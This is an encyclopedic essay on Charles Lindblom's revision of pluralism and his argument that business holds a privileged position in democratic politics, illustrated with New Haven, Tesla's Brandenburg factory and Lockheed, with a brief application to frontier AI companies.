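# The privileged position of business: Lindblom's revision of pluralism and frontier AI companies

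## Pluralism and mutual adjustment: the theory Lindblom started from

The privileged position of business is an idea in political science about why elected governments defer to private firms. The American scholar Charles Lindblom (1917–2018) gave it its best-known form in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that voters hold officials responsible for jobs, prices and growth, but business decisions produce most of those results, so officials treat business with a care they show no other group. The argument now also applies to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because governments want to regulate them and also want them to keep investing.

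Lindblom trained as an economist at the University of Chicago and taught economics and political science at Yale. In the 1950s and 1960s he and his Yale colleague Robert Dahl (1915–2014) were leading exponents of pluralism, the theory that public policy emerges from competition among many groups, none of which dominates across all issues. Both later changed their minds about business, but their early work described how a democracy without a ruling group could work. Lindblom also argued that such a democracy could make better decisions than a central planner.

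They also called real representative democracies "polyarchies", from the Greek for rule by many, to distinguish them from the democratic ideal. In the ideal, a government responds equally to all its citizens, which Dahl thought no country had achieved. A polyarchy has elected officials, regular and fair elections, votes for practically all adults, and the freedom to speak, to organise and to get information from more than one source. How close it comes to the ideal depends a good deal on what happens between elections, which Dahl went on to study in a single city.

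### Who governed New Haven

In *Who Governs?* (1961) Dahl asked who actually governs when nearly every adult may vote but wealth, knowledge, social position and access to officials are unequal. He studied New Haven, Connecticut, where the inequality was easy to see. In 1957 the city's fifty largest property owners, most of them corporations, made up less than one-sixteenth of one per cent of taxpayers but held nearly a third of the assessed value of its real property. Earlier studies of Muncie, Indiana, and of Atlanta had found a social and economic elite running the city behind a democratic front, and New Haven seemed likely to be similar.

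Dahl distrusted that kind of inference. A list of rich people shows who could have influence, but not whether they use it. *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book, calls confusing potential power with actual power perhaps the most common basic error in the field. Dahl therefore traced decisions in three "issue-areas": party nominations for public office, urban redevelopment and public education. He used interviews and public records to identify everyone who had a part in these decisions between 1955 and 1959. He defined a person as having "direct influence" if they successfully initiated or vetoed a policy proposal. He could then ask whether the same people appeared in every area, came from the same social stratum and agreed with one another.

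In each area, Dahl found that only a handful of people had much direct influence. Most citizens had little or none, but they had some indirect influence because elected leaders considered voters' real or imagined wishes and read election results as approval or warning. Dahl acknowledged that this was far from rule by the people, but he found many sets of leaders, each with a different mix of resources, and no single group in control. He considered five ways in which the leaders might fit their policies together and rejected one outright, secret control by the "Economic Notables", the city's leading business figures. None of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed hinted at a cabal, and several years of investigation found no evidence of one. Silence in interviews would be weak evidence by itself, but Dahl added that in cities where Notables supposedly ruled in secret, scholars and reporters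 had uncovered the arrangement without great difficulty.

He found instead a pattern of leadership that changed over time. Before 1953, separate leaders ran separate areas and mostly left each other alone. Under Mayor Lee, a coalition formed around him, while the political parties kept fighting each other openly.

Dahl's explanation was historical. Until about 1840, a small group of patrician families held wealth, education, social standing and public office. Industrialists then took over the wealth. Politicians from immigrant families lacked money and social standing, but their popularity with voters won them office and city jobs to hand out. The inequalities remained, but the same people no longer held every advantage, and Dahl called the result a system of "dispersed inequalities". Stone (2009), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, points out that much of this explanation rests on a view of modernisation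 in which popular elections and specialised roles replace rule by notables. If that view is right, dispersal is a general feature of modern societies. One city is limited evidence for such a broad claim, and Dahl himself wrote that with a single community he could do no more than explore.

### Small steps

Lindblom, as an economist, worried about whether the same system could produce sensible policy if power really was dispersed among dozens of officials and groups, each attending to its own concerns. In a footnote to *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961), a conference paper, he wrote that a political scientist asks whether such processes guard against an overconcentration of power, while he was asking whether they help with rational choice. The footnote matters for everything he wrote later because it shows him working within the pluralist tradition, accepting its picture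 of many contending groups and studying the quality of the decisions.

Two years earlier, Lindblom had introduced the subject in *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959) with the example of an administrator who must make policy on inflation. The administrator could rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, list every possible policy, including the abolition of markets, and calculate which policy best achieves those values. Or he could aim to keep prices level, consider one or two other goals, and disregard most other social values for the time being. Lindblom called the first approach the "root" method and the second the "branch" method, or successive limited comparisons. Both labels appear in a table from the article reproduced by the University of Utah. The branch method is now usually called incremental policymaking, in which government moves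 in small steps from its existing policies and each step corrects the one before.

Lindblom thought nobody could follow the root method, which textbooks of the day recommended. The federal budget document ran to 2,000 pages, and the committee hearings on it to many thousands more. No person or committee could make all the comparisons that a full overview requires. The people making the decision also disagree about what they want. The incremental method avoids both difficulties. An official compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, considers only their differences, and expects to revisit the decision. The participants don't have to settle their values beforehand. Legislators with different aims can agree on a sales tax, and a buyer can choose a car without first specifying how much he values speed relative to looks.

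Abram Bergson, a Harvard economist who commented on the 1961 paper, objected that even a small government action tends to have pervasive effects on what people produce and buy, and that an official needs some guiding principles to judge those effects at all. This is a strong objection if the official works alone. Lindblom conceded that incremental decision-makers neglect important consequences, but answered that other people would deal with them.

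### Coordination without a coordinator

He illustrated this with a highway programme. A president and his advisers want new roads for defence, congestion relief and economic development. They ignore road deaths, the homes in the way, the profits of existing toll roads and the effect on churchgoing. When the plan reaches Congress, representatives of the states and the toll-road authorities raise some of the concerns the planners left out. Administrators take up others when they carry out the programme. Years later, churchmen notice that too many people are out driving on Sundays and look for a remedy, without necessarily connecting the problem to the highway bill. Each participant considers only some of the programme's effects, but together they may consider all the important ones.

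Lindblom called this process partisan mutual adjustment. Parties with different aims coordinate without a central planner by bargaining with, responding to and anticipating one another. He devoted *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965) to the idea. Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' reading notes, summarizes the book's definition as people coordinating without anyone coordinating them, without a dominant common purpose, and without rules that fully prescribe their relations to one another.

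A city might have to set a limit on smoke from a factory. Residents downwind want clean air. The union wants to protect jobs, though some of its members live downwind too. The firm wants to delay buying equipment, and the health department wants fewer cases of bronchitis. The department proposes halving the smoke within a year. The firm produces a cost estimate, the union offers to support filters if there are no layoffs, and the residents warn the council that the issue will affect their votes at the next election. The council settles on a cut of one fifth over two years. Nobody has worked out the best level of smoke for the city, and the four parties could not have agreed on what "best" meant. Two winters later, the department finds that bronchitis has hardly fallen, because the worst smoke collects on still days. The council adds a tighter limit for those days, which the firm only weakly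 opposes because the filters have turned out cheaper than it feared.

Lindblom called most of this strategic adjustment, which includes persuasion, bargaining and pressure. He also described two quieter forms. In atomistic adjustment, a party ignores the effect of its decisions on others and leaves them to cope. A laundry, for example, might cope by moving upwind. In deferential adjustment, a party avoids doing anything that would hurt another, sometimes out of respect for the other's area of responsibility and sometimes to prevent a countermove. The health department might leave the timing of night shifts alone because that is the union's business.

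Pluralists usually defended such arrangements as a protection against abuse of power. According to Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, Lindblom also claimed that policy made by many independent organisations is more rational, balanced and legitimate than policy made by a central authority. In the 1961 paper he presented this as a set of hypotheses. Any value that a group considers important can gain influence somewhere in the process. Widely shared or intensely held values will tend to count for more than others. Groups whose frustration threatens the system can make that threat plain, so others can choose to make concessions in return for their consent.

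Lindblom added that the processes of adjustment must meet "certain conditions yet to be defined by research". He did not list these conditions, but his argument relies on two of them.

The theory requires every important interest to have a defender. Lindblom asked only that each interest be "somewhere influential", not that it have a voice in every decision. *Assessing incrementalism*, a later reappraisal, traces this idea to the 1959 article's claim that every important interest has its watchdog. In the smoke case, the condition fails if the wind carries the smoke over the city line to a village with no vote in the city and no organisation of its own. The council could then adjust for decades without ever considering the village.

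Mutual adjustment also requires that no participant be able to block correction everywhere. Small steps are tolerable because later steps can correct their mistakes. If the firm could stop any tighter limit, whether in the council, the health department or court, the mistake about still days would remain, however well the residents argued. Lindblom came close to stating this condition when he compared satisfactory and unsatisfactory adjustment with competition and monopoly in a market. In both cases, he wrote, one judges the outcome by the process that produced it, so a process with a monopolist loses its claim to approval.

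Still, Lindblom was relaxed about a good deal of inequality. He thought some groups might have to accept gross disparities in influence to win others' consent to constitutional democracy. He counted it an advantage of the system that they could make this concession, though he admitted that it sometimes turned into blackmail, "as perhaps it has been in the fight against desegregation". It is hard to distinguish such a concession from a general veto, and the paper gives no test for doing so.

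### Business as one participant among others

The firm in the smoke example has lawyers and cost estimates, but it takes part on the same footing as the union and the residents. Early pluralists saw business in much the same way. When Lindblom listed what the highway planners ignored, he put toll-road profits and car sales in the same sentence as road deaths and organised religion. He named the parties to mutual adjustment as the President, the budget director, legislators, committees, administrators and "countless private groups", and did not list firms separately.

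Dahl did examine business separately, and concluded that the Economic Notables had "only limited direct influence" on the decisions of local government. He thought this a paradox, given their resources, and tried to explain it. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, a critic of the study, summarises the finding a little differently. He says that downtown business could often block proposals that directly affected its economic interests but seldom took the initiative, and that the mayor and his aides devised new programmes and then sold them to the business community. Dahl's own definition counts a successful veto as direct influence, so business had a fair amount of it on matters that directly affected its interests. A pluralist can accept that a group is strong where it has most at stake, as long as it is not strong everywhere. But Dahl's three areas did not include taxation or the regulation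 of firms, where evidence about business influence would be most useful.

In 1976 Dahl and Lindblom, by then critics of their earlier pluralist work, admitted that they had been wrong to give businessmen "the same interest-group role as other groups" (quoted in Paul Pierson, *Goodbye to Pluralism?*, 2015).

### Frontier AI companies

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and analyse across many subjects instead of doing one job. The term refers mainly to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. It also covers Meta and xAI to the extent that their models keep pace. It excludes businesses that build products on other firms' models, as well as suppliers on which the frontier companies depend, such as the chipmaker Nvidia. Google had a large and profitable business before it sold AI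 models, while OpenAI and Anthropic began as AI developers. An early pluralist would have seen each of these companies as one of many groups with a stake in AI policy, alongside unions, publishers, civil-liberties organisations and government departments, and would have expected it to win on some issues and lose on others.

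## How Dahl and Lindblom came to revise pluralism

Dahl studied power in New Haven by picking policy decisions and finding out who got their way. During the 1960s and early 1970s, several critics argued that this method misses some of the most important uses of power, which leave no decision to study.

### What a study of decisions can miss

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider raised part of the problem in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), a year before *Who Governs?* appeared. He found that the groups pluralists saw competing for influence mostly represented business and better-off citizens. Most people belonged to no organisation that lobbied for them. He wrote that in "the pluralist heaven" the chorus "sings with a strong upper-class accent". He also argued that any political system encourages some conflicts and keeps others out of politics, which he called the "mobilization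 of bias".

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used this idea to criticize Dahl in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They agreed that someone who wins an open fight has power, but argued that a group also has power if it can limit public debate to issues that don't harm it. A researcher who starts from the decisions a city made will miss the issues that never reached its agenda. In the example of the factory smoke, the residents might never complain because they expect the council to side with the firm. Dahl's researchers would then find no decision about smoke and conclude that the firm had no influence over it. Bachrach and Baratz also noted that, by Dahl's own account, the Economic Notables had little interest in two of his three issue-areas. Many of them lived in the suburbs and sent their children to private schools, so party nominations and the city's schools hardly concerned them. Their lack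 of influence in those areas is poor evidence that they were weak elsewhere.

The residents in this version of the example still have a grievance. Steven Lukes, a British social theorist, argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the most effective use of power prevents grievances from forming by shaping what people want and what they think is possible. Residents who grew up believing they couldn't have good wages without smoke might not complain even to each other.

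Nelson Polsby, a pluralist who had worked with Dahl in New Haven, raised a serious objection. An unlimited number of things fail to happen in any city, and he asked how a researcher could decide which of them showed somebody's power. The problem is greatest for Lukes, because an observer who thinks contented people have a grievance must claim to know their interests better than they do. It is smaller for Bachrach and Baratz, because researchers can find evidence of complaints that were never raised in public. Residents may tell an interviewer what they would never tell the council, and a researcher can compare cities, as Matthew Crenson did with air pollution in 1971.

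### The preface of 1976

In *Neo-Pluralism* (1983), John Manley argues that Dahl and Lindblom changed their minds because American government had disappointed them, from the Vietnam War and Watergate to persistent unemployment and inequality. Manley, a Stanford political scientist who preferred Marxist class analysis, was a hostile reader, but the passages he quotes from their 1976 preface to *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* support him. When they published the book in 1953, they expected Americans to accept the "valid elements in socialist thought" and to choose between public and private ownership on practical grounds. "We were wrong," they wrote in the preface. They found the political system "both sluggish and feckless" on poverty, racial inequality, health care and other long-standing problems, and they thought the distribution of income had hardly changed.

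Their explanation began with wealth. Money, education, social status and access to organisations all help a person to influence others. These are political resources, so a society that distributes them unequally gives its citizens unequal influence, including over the government. The government then responds more to better-off citizens, and its policies help preserve the inequality that made those citizens influential. Dahl and Lindblom concluded that the United States could not become much more democratic without redistributing wealth and income.

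This was a large retreat for Dahl from the "dispersed inequalities" he had described in New Haven. In the preface, he and Lindblom wrote that education, status and access to organisations "tend to cluster with wealth and income". If advantages cluster, a citizen who lacks one probably lacks the others too, and so has little to make up for the lack.

Later figures support the step from wealth to political resources. Pierson notes in *Goodbye to Pluralism?* that Dahl and Lindblom were writing near the low point of modern American economic inequality. The richest 1 per cent have since more than doubled their share of national income, to roughly a fifth. The top 0.01 per cent supplied 40 per cent of federal campaign contributions in 2012, up from 10 to 15 per cent before the early 1990s. It is harder to show that these resources produce influence. Pierson cites a large lobbying study by Baumgartner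 and colleagues (2009), who found "virtually no linkage" between groups' resources and policy outcomes. He thinks political scientists have looked for influence in the wrong places, much as Bachrach and Baratz thought Dahl had. He may be right, but whether unequal resources lead to unequal influence is still disputed.

Dahl and Lindblom's admission about business went further than their argument about wealth. A rich group might just have more of what every group has, such as lobbyists and campaign money. They now wrote that businessmen play a part in politics "qualitatively different from that of any interest group". A big enough union could in principle match a firm's spending on lobbying, but it could not make the firm's investments. Governments depend on those investments but cannot order them, so they have to induce them.

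### *Politics and Markets* and its readers

Lindblom developed this point in *Politics and Markets* (1977), which compares market democracies with communist and other systems and sets out the privileged position of business at length. He ended by saying that the large private corporation "fits oddly into democratic theory and vision", then added, "Indeed, it does not fit."

The American Political Science Association gave the book its most prestigious prize. Michael Walzer, a political philosopher and democratic socialist, reviewed it for The New York Review of Books in July 1978. He concluded that the study of interest groups had been, on the whole, "an elaborate way of missing the point". He wrote that Marxists had always insisted on the power of business but had seldom explained in detail how it works. Writers on elites had shown that the same people often held high posts in government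 and the economy, but this overlap could not explain why business also gets its way without it. Walzer thought Lindblom, writing as a liberal, had supplied the missing explanation.

Walzer also found the outline of a socialist programme in the book. Lindblom had written sympathetically about Yugoslavia, where firms sold their products in a market but workers helped run them. Walzer imagined the same arrangement in a democracy, although he admitted that Lindblom only hinted at it. Some Marxists went further and wrongly concluded that Lindblom had joined their side. He still thought polyarchy protected people far better than communist rule did. In his first book, *Unions and Capitalism* (1949), he had argued that strong unions and a competitive price system could not easily coexist. In 1977 he still expected union power to become "too much" for private enterprise long before it matched the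 power of business.

The oil company Mobil attacked the book in a paid advertisement in *The New York Times*. Walzer joked that Mobil's officers had presumably not used their own money, a reference to Lindblom's argument that corporations spend heavily on promoting free enterprise and so help to form the opinions that voters later express. Few of Mobil's opponents could have afforded to reply with an advertisement of their own. Still, the advertisement is weak evidence for Lindblom's main claim, which concerns investment. Early pluralists would have expected any well-funded group to buy publicity when it felt threatened, and the purchase suggests that Mobil did not take public support for granted.

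### Ordinary issues and grand issues

Lindblom continued to defend incrementalism. In the 1976 preface, he and Dahl called it "an intelligent adaptation" to a society in which change is slow and difficult anyway. They blamed the slowness partly on the number of people who could veto a proposal, and they thought small steps would add up faster if reformers removed some of these vetoes. They recommended incremental change as a way of "smuggling" social reform into society, and wished that more people would learn the skill.

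Lindblom returned to incrementalism in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), twenty years after the original article. Readers had often confused incremental analysis, a way of comparing policies, with incremental politics, a pattern of small changes. He defended the analysis on the same grounds as before. He also denied that small steps must favour the status quo, arguing that a quick series of them can change a society more than a large reform that comes once in a generation.

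Lindblom was now much more doubtful about partisan mutual adjustment, and limited his praise of it to ordinary issues, such as the route of a highway or the limit on a factory's smoke. Many groups take part in these disputes and respond to one another. Grand issues concern the economic order itself. In *Politics and Markets* he had listed the private enterprise system, the autonomy of corporations, the distribution of income and wealth, and the restriction of union demands to what business can profitably afford. Groups barely compete over these issues, politicians seldom raise them, and most citizens take the existing arrangements for granted. He thought citizens did so largely because business and other advantaged groups had taught them to, a view close to Lukes's.

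Lindblom's distinction between grand issues and other issues addresses a weakness in his earlier theory, which relied on every important interest having a defender. On a grand issue, the people who would gain from a change may have no defender, because hardly anyone proposes the change. Small policy steps then correct mistakes within the economic order without ever changing the order itself.

The line between ordinary and grand issues is not always clear. A tax on profits, for example, could be either, depending on the rate. Grand issues also sometimes reach the agenda. Britain's Labour Party campaigned openly for public ownership in 1945, won the election, and nationalised the coal mines and the railways. Lindblom's explanation for the silence on grand issues, indoctrination, is also open to question. Manley cites a survey published in 1964 in which ordinary Americans supported economic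 equality more than the country's elites did. If so, indoctrination cannot fully explain why redistribution received so little attention. Manley adds that neither major party offered voters a choice between capitalism and socialism. This fits Bachrach and Baratz's account, in which people have wants that never reach the agenda, better than it fits Lukes's.

### A charge against political science

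Lindblom gave his presidential address to the American Political Science Association in September 1981 and published it as *Another State of Mind* (1982). He accused his fellow political scientists of accepting a flattering picture of liberal democracy, in which citizens use government to solve their common problems. He said they neglected the possibility that advantaged groups use government to keep their advantages.

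One of Lindblom's examples was research on political socialisation, the process by which people acquire their political beliefs. Mainstream scholars usually studied it as a kind of education, in which children learn to be citizens. Lindblom wanted them to ask whether it also teaches people to accept inequalities they might otherwise oppose. He cited standard studies of children's political learning alongside Lukes and the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who had written about how a ruling class wins consent.

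Lindblom, who had helped to build the mainstream account of democracy, considered the radical account badly flawed too. He asked only that mainstream political scientists "bring it in from the cold" and test it.

### One theory or two?

Dahl and Lindblom presented their later views as a correction of pluralism. Manley thought they now held two incompatible theories, which he called pluralism I and pluralism II. Pluralism I is the theory of their early work. Pluralism II retains most of it, but also holds that business has a privileged position and that the country needs "major structural reforms".

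Dahl and Lindblom expected the reforms to come in small steps, through existing institutions. Manley's best argument was to ask how institutions that favoured business so strongly would produce reforms at its expense. He suspected that "structural reform" was just another name for faster incremental change, with ownership and class left much as they were. He also complained that Dahl and Lindblom wanted to redistribute wealth but gave no principle for deciding how much inequality is just. They put much of the blame on the public's "irrational commitment" to private ownership. Manley thought this mistook an effect of capitalism for its cause.

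Manley also asked how unequal groups can become before a system is no longer pluralist. In *Dilemmas of Pluralist Democracy* (1982), Dahl had rejected as "absurd" the idea that pluralists think all interests can defend themselves equally well. Manley accepted that pluralists had never claimed this, but he argued that pluralism needs at least a rough balance between groups. If one group has a large and lasting advantage, he argued, a theory of elites or classes describes the system better. Neither Dahl nor Lindblom had said how much inequality a pluralist system could have.

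Dahl and Lindblom both replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*, and Manley answered them in *Pluralism and Class* (1983). In his reply, *Comment on Manley* (1983), Dahl cited studies of worker-managed firms, including the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain. Such firms offer a way to change ownership without putting the economy under central command. Dahl had already argued in his 1982 book that a socialist economy could be decentralised and contain as many independent organisations as a capitalist one, or more. Manley objected that this made the change sound too easy, since owners would use their power to resist it.

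Lindblom still did not advocate central control. Kolderie's *Two Different Ways of Doing Something* (May 1983) reports a then-recent talk in which Lindblom challenged the assumption that urgent and complex problems require more central control.

Manley's charge of contradiction is too strong, because a person can consistently believe that a society needs large changes and that small steps are the best way to make them. Dahl and Lindblom kept their belief in independent organisations, so "revision" is a fair word for what they did to pluralism as an ideal, though too mild for what they did to it as a description of American politics. If the issues that matter most to business seldom come into dispute, the old description is wrong even if business loses many ordinary disputes. This was also a problem for their plan for reform, which relied on steady pressure from voters and politicians over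 issues that, by Lindblom's own account, they hardly ever raised.

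## The argument for a privileged position, premise by premise

Lindblom set out the argument in chapter 13 of *Politics and Markets*, drawing on his earlier discussion of how far consumers control firms. He did not number his steps, but the reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Firms decide matters of public consequence, such as how many people to hire, where to build and which technology to use, and consumers only partly control those decisions.
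2. A government can forbid firms to do many things but cannot order them to invest, so it has to induce them.
3. Voters hold officials responsible for the results, above all for jobs, prices and growth.
4. Officials therefore defer to business, without bribery or pressure.

### What consumers control

Lindblom thought consumers had little more than a veto. They can refuse a product, but the firm decides what to offer. In *Politics is no Match for Business* (2022), Hans Blokland lists other decisions that Lindblom thought the market leaves to managers. Managers can aim for profit this year or in ten years' time, and they have to invest before anyone knows what customers will want. They also have a wide choice of where to build, how to organise the work and what to pay themselves. A driver comparing two cars on price and range has no say in which town gets the factory.

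The usual objection is that competition determines most of these choices. In the textbook model Nelson describes in *On the Complexities and Limits of Market*, rivalry between firms keeps production efficient and fits it to what users want. A firm that builds in an expensive town will lose customers to a cheaper rival, so its managers have little real choice. Gardiner Means (1983), in *Corporate Power in the Marketplace*, replied that many industries don't work like this. Where a firm has only a few competitors, its managers estimate costs and demand, guess what the others will do, then set a price and hold it for some time. His reply covers only concentrated industries, but even where a firm has many competitors, competition cannot determine a choice whose costs nobody can know in advance.

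The argument for deference doesn't depend much on who is right about managers' freedom of choice. If competition dictated every decision, a firm would leave any town where its costs were too high, even if its managers liked it there, and officials who wanted to keep the firm would have to lower its costs. Strict competition could therefore make officials more deferential. Managers' freedom matters more to a different complaint, that unelected people are making public decisions.

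### Inducement and ordinary exchange

A government can fine a factory for polluting a river, but in peacetime it can rarely order anyone to build a factory. Lindblom also thought the prospect of sales was too weak a motive for large-scale investment. "On so slender a foundation no great productive system can be established," he wrote, in a passage Walzer quoted in The New York Review of Books. Governments therefore encourage investment with tariffs, tax relief, roads, research and other benefits that raise profits or reduce risk.

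In *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987), David Vogel objected that businessmen are not the only people who need inducements to do their jobs. Nurses and teachers, for example, expect wages and pensions. If a firm also gets something in return for what it supplies, this looks like an ordinary exchange rather than a privilege.

One difference is that a nurse receives money for an agreed amount of work, while firms often receive a change in public policy, such as a lower tax rate or a looser limit on pollution. These changes affect people who had no part in the bargain. Often no contract binds the firms either, so a government may cut the tax on profits only for firms to pay the money to their shareholders. But other groups have also won policy concessions by withholding their cooperation. Britain's senior hospital doctors, for example, kept the right to treat private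 patients when they joined the National Health Service in 1948. Business differs from the doctors mainly in the range of policies it can influence, since almost every area of policy affects somebody's investment. This range is enough to make its position unusually strong, though Dahl and Lindblom's claim that it is "qualitatively different" may go too far.

The inducement a government must offer a firm also depends on the firm's alternatives. Thomas McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, a paper for the Rand Corporation, found that American defence contractors accepted close supervision in return for assured profits. Many of them had no other customer. The Atomic Energy Commission offered assured profits without close supervision to firms that would build experimental nuclear power plants. Only a few accepted, without much enthusiasm, because the firms could make plenty of money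 elsewhere. A government that buys a great deal can also threaten to stop buying. Robert Skidelsky (1978), in *Preceptoral*, a review of Lindblom's book, pointed out that the British government was already using its purchases to make firms follow its pay guidelines.

Robert Hessen, who edited *Does Big Business Rule America?* (1981), a collection of essays against Lindblom, attacked him on moral grounds. In a passage from his introduction quoted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek, Hessen wrote that Lindblom saw nothing wrong with suppressing economic freedom as long as a democracy did it. Hessen argued that if politics decides everything, it hardly matters whether the dictator is one man or a majority of the voters. This is a serious argument against central planning, which Lindblom also opposed. Walzer read Lindblom as tracing the power of business to a legitimate fear of authoritarian rule.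 An owner's right to refuse to invest may well be a valuable liberty, but officials who want the investment still have to attract it.

### What voters punish

Lindblom thought a depression, high unemployment or inflation could bring down a government. But voters also punish governments for wars, scandals and broken promises, and sometimes they just get tired of the party in power. Britain's Conservatives lost heavily in 1997 even though the economy was growing.

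Lindblom's premise survives this objection because officials only have to believe that a bad economy could lose them the next election. Edward Tufte argued in *The Political Control of the Economy* (1978) that governments try to raise voters' incomes shortly before elections. Later researchers found this pattern in some countries but little sign of it in others, so the belief probably varies in strength. It should also matter less to officials who don't answer to voters, such as judges and many civil servants.

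Lindblom argued that officials who defer to business for the sake of jobs are not just doing what voters want, because voters want the jobs but firms set the terms. A voter may want a factory without wanting the tax exemption that comes with it, and elections seldom let voters choose one without the other.

### Deference without pressure

Lindblom wrote that an official who understands his position will give business its privileges and "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so." Government and business leaders run public affairs between them, and the official knows that the system works only if they cooperate. Some of this cooperation happens in meetings that citizens cannot attend, but Lindblom thought anticipation mattered more. An official may drop a proposal before any firm has heard of it because he expects firms to respond badly.

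Business still loses many political fights. Neil Mitchell, in *Conspicuous Corporation*, finds that it often loses when it faces a "virtuous politician". Skidelsky agreed that American business could veto policy, citing the sabotage of President Carter's energy plan in Congress. He thought this was less true of Europe, where governments and unions could resist. The economist Cedric Sandford thought British unions had as much control over output and employment as business had.

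Lindblom never claimed that business always wins. Blokland quotes him as writing that businessmen "get a great deal" and that recession or stagnation follows when they do not get enough. In 1977 he thought that government was slowly gaining authority at their expense. But he had no measure of "enough", so if business lost and the economy grew, he could say that business had already got enough. He reasoned the same way about Britain, whose long stagnation some people blamed on the unions. He was unsure whether they were right, but he said that if they were, it would show how much influence business needs. Blokland thinks Britain's later history proved him right, because Margaret Thatcher's governments greatly weakened the unions after 1979. This is weak proof, because many voters had turned against the unions after a winter of strikes, and a pluralist could explain her victory that way.

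A better test would compare proposals that are equally popular with voters but put different amounts of investment at risk. If officials weaken the proposals that put more investment at risk, they are probably deferring to business.

### Tesla in Brandenburg

In November 2019 Elon Musk chose Grünheide, a town outside Berlin, for Tesla's first European car factory. Grünheide is in Brandenburg, a state with about 2.5 million people and an economy that produced about €74 billion a year. Many residents had left the state after German reunification. Blokland, who uses the factory to illustrate Lindblom's argument, puts the investment at about €5 billion and the initial workforce at 12,000.

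Neither voters nor car buyers had chosen the site of Tesla's factory, which other German states had also wanted. Politicians in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, which lost out, argued about who was to blame. The state's premier said she had not been involved in the failed talks with Tesla, and her former economics minister said she had. They evidently expected voters to care that the state had failed to get the factory.

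Brandenburg could not order Tesla to come, but it could make the site easier to build on. The project required new zoning plans and access roads, and 300 hectares of forest had to be cleared. It also required moving the railway station two kilometres, at a cost of €50 million. An independent expert called this a disguised subsidy, but the state government denied it. The site was in the driest part of Germany, and in its first phase the factory would use as much water as a town of 40,000 people. The state's premier, Dietmar Woidke, and its economics minister, Jörg Steinbach, both belonged to the Social Democrats, a party with close ties to the unions. They met Musk several times, and Steinbach posted a photograph from a "very relaxed" evening with him and his family. Steinbach also told an interviewer that Musk had promised to respect German labour law, and a Twitter user asked why he needed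 to promise this when the law applied anyway.

The permits still came late. Tesla had planned to start production in July 2021, but at the beginning of 2022 it had only provisional permits. The authorities had to complete environmental checks and public consultations, and local groups had the right to appeal. Tesla complained to the regional administrative court that German procedures were too slow for projects that would help fight climate change. The German chancellor attended the factory's opening on 22 March 2022, about eight months behind schedule.

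The delay shows a limit to deference. Woidke and Steinbach badly wanted the factory, but they could not take away residents' right to object, and judges do not lose their jobs when a region loses investment. A defender of Lindblom would answer that Tesla built the whole factory on provisional permits, so by the time the authorities made their final decision, a refusal would have meant closing a finished plant.

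Even so, it is hard to tell deference from agreement here. Many people in Brandenburg wanted well-paid jobs, and many Germans wanted electric cars, so a government that ignored Tesla's interests might have approved the factory anyway. The terms, especially the public money for the station, are better evidence of deference than the approval itself. It would help to know how the state treated a project that needed as much forest and water but offered few jobs.

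### Corruption, monopoly and regulatory capture

An official is corrupt if he makes a public decision in return for a private benefit. The American aircraft maker Lockheed benefited from both corruption and deference in the 1970s. In 1971 Congress guaranteed $250 million of bank loans to the company, after the plan passed the Senate by one vote. Supporters feared that Lockheed's collapse would cost tens of thousands of jobs, and senators could give that reason publicly to defend their votes. A few years later Lockheed admitted that it had paid foreign officials to help it sell aircraft, and in 1983 a Tokyo court convicted Kakuei Tanaka, a former prime minister of Japan, of taking its bribes. Unlike the senators, Tanaka had to hide his reason. Campaign donations make corruption and deference harder to tell apart, because a legislator may want both the jobs and the money.

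A monopoly has power over its customers because they have nowhere else to go. American law has restricted monopoly since the Sherman Act of 1890. *The Regulation of American Industry* explains that one section of the act deals with collusion between firms and another with monopolisation. A firm can have a privileged position without doing either. Volkswagen, Kia and the French group PSA compete for the same drivers, but Blokland notes that Slovakia attracted all of them with free land and infrastructure and years without corporate tax. The car industry came to earn a quarter of the country's export revenue. Splitting these companies up would not have helped the Slovak government, because it was competing with other countries for their factories.

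Regulatory capture happens when an agency that should regulate an industry in the public interest serves the industry instead. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that firms often seek regulation because it can keep out new competitors. An agency may come to depend on firms for information, and its staff may hope to work for them later. Each firm also has a great deal at stake, while most consumers have too little at stake to follow the details. In a Partisan Review symposium (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson warned that any group, not just business, could seize a government bureau for its own advantage, and he named the consumer advocate Ralph Nader as an example.

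Lindblom thought that business often controlled the agencies meant to regulate it, according to McNaugher, but his main argument doesn't require this. A finance minister who cuts a tax to save jobs may be serving the public as well as she can. Capture can also occur where nobody fears for investment. Ramanna, in *Thin Political Markets*, describes how the United States makes its accounting rules, which determine what counts as a profit or an asset. Few outsiders pay attention, and experts immersed in the specialised work of business dominate the process. Ministers don't expect the definition of an asset to close factories, so deference explains little here. It is harder to say whether this is capture, because somebody has to understand the rules, and the experts may sincerely believe that their rules are good for everyone.

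### Money, organisation and access

A complete ban on lobbying would leave officials just as dependent on investment. Lindblom made a separate claim that business had advantages in elections and interest-group politics that no other group could match. Businesses can spend company money on politics. According to Blokland, about 12,000 registered lobbyists worked in Washington in 2021, with a combined budget of $3.7 billion that came mainly from companies and business organisations. A company also has lawyers, offices and paid staff before any dispute begins, while residents who oppose it have to find each other and meet in the evenings. Executives already know officials from talking to them about jobs and investment, and Lindblom thought neither side would notice when an executive began to speak as a citizen with political opinions.

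The evidence that resources are unequal is strong, but the lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues casts doubt on their effect. Business differs from other groups more in its access than in its money or staff, because that access comes partly from officials' need for investment.

### Do voters control business or business the voters?

Lindblom's third claim was that business may shape what citizens want. In a democracy, voters' wishes are supposed to control the government. If business has helped to form those wishes, popular control becomes circular, because voters ask for what business already prefers. Lindblom called for more research on this possibility, though he sometimes wrote as if he had settled it. He described people's core political beliefs as the product of a "rigged, lopsided competition of ideas".

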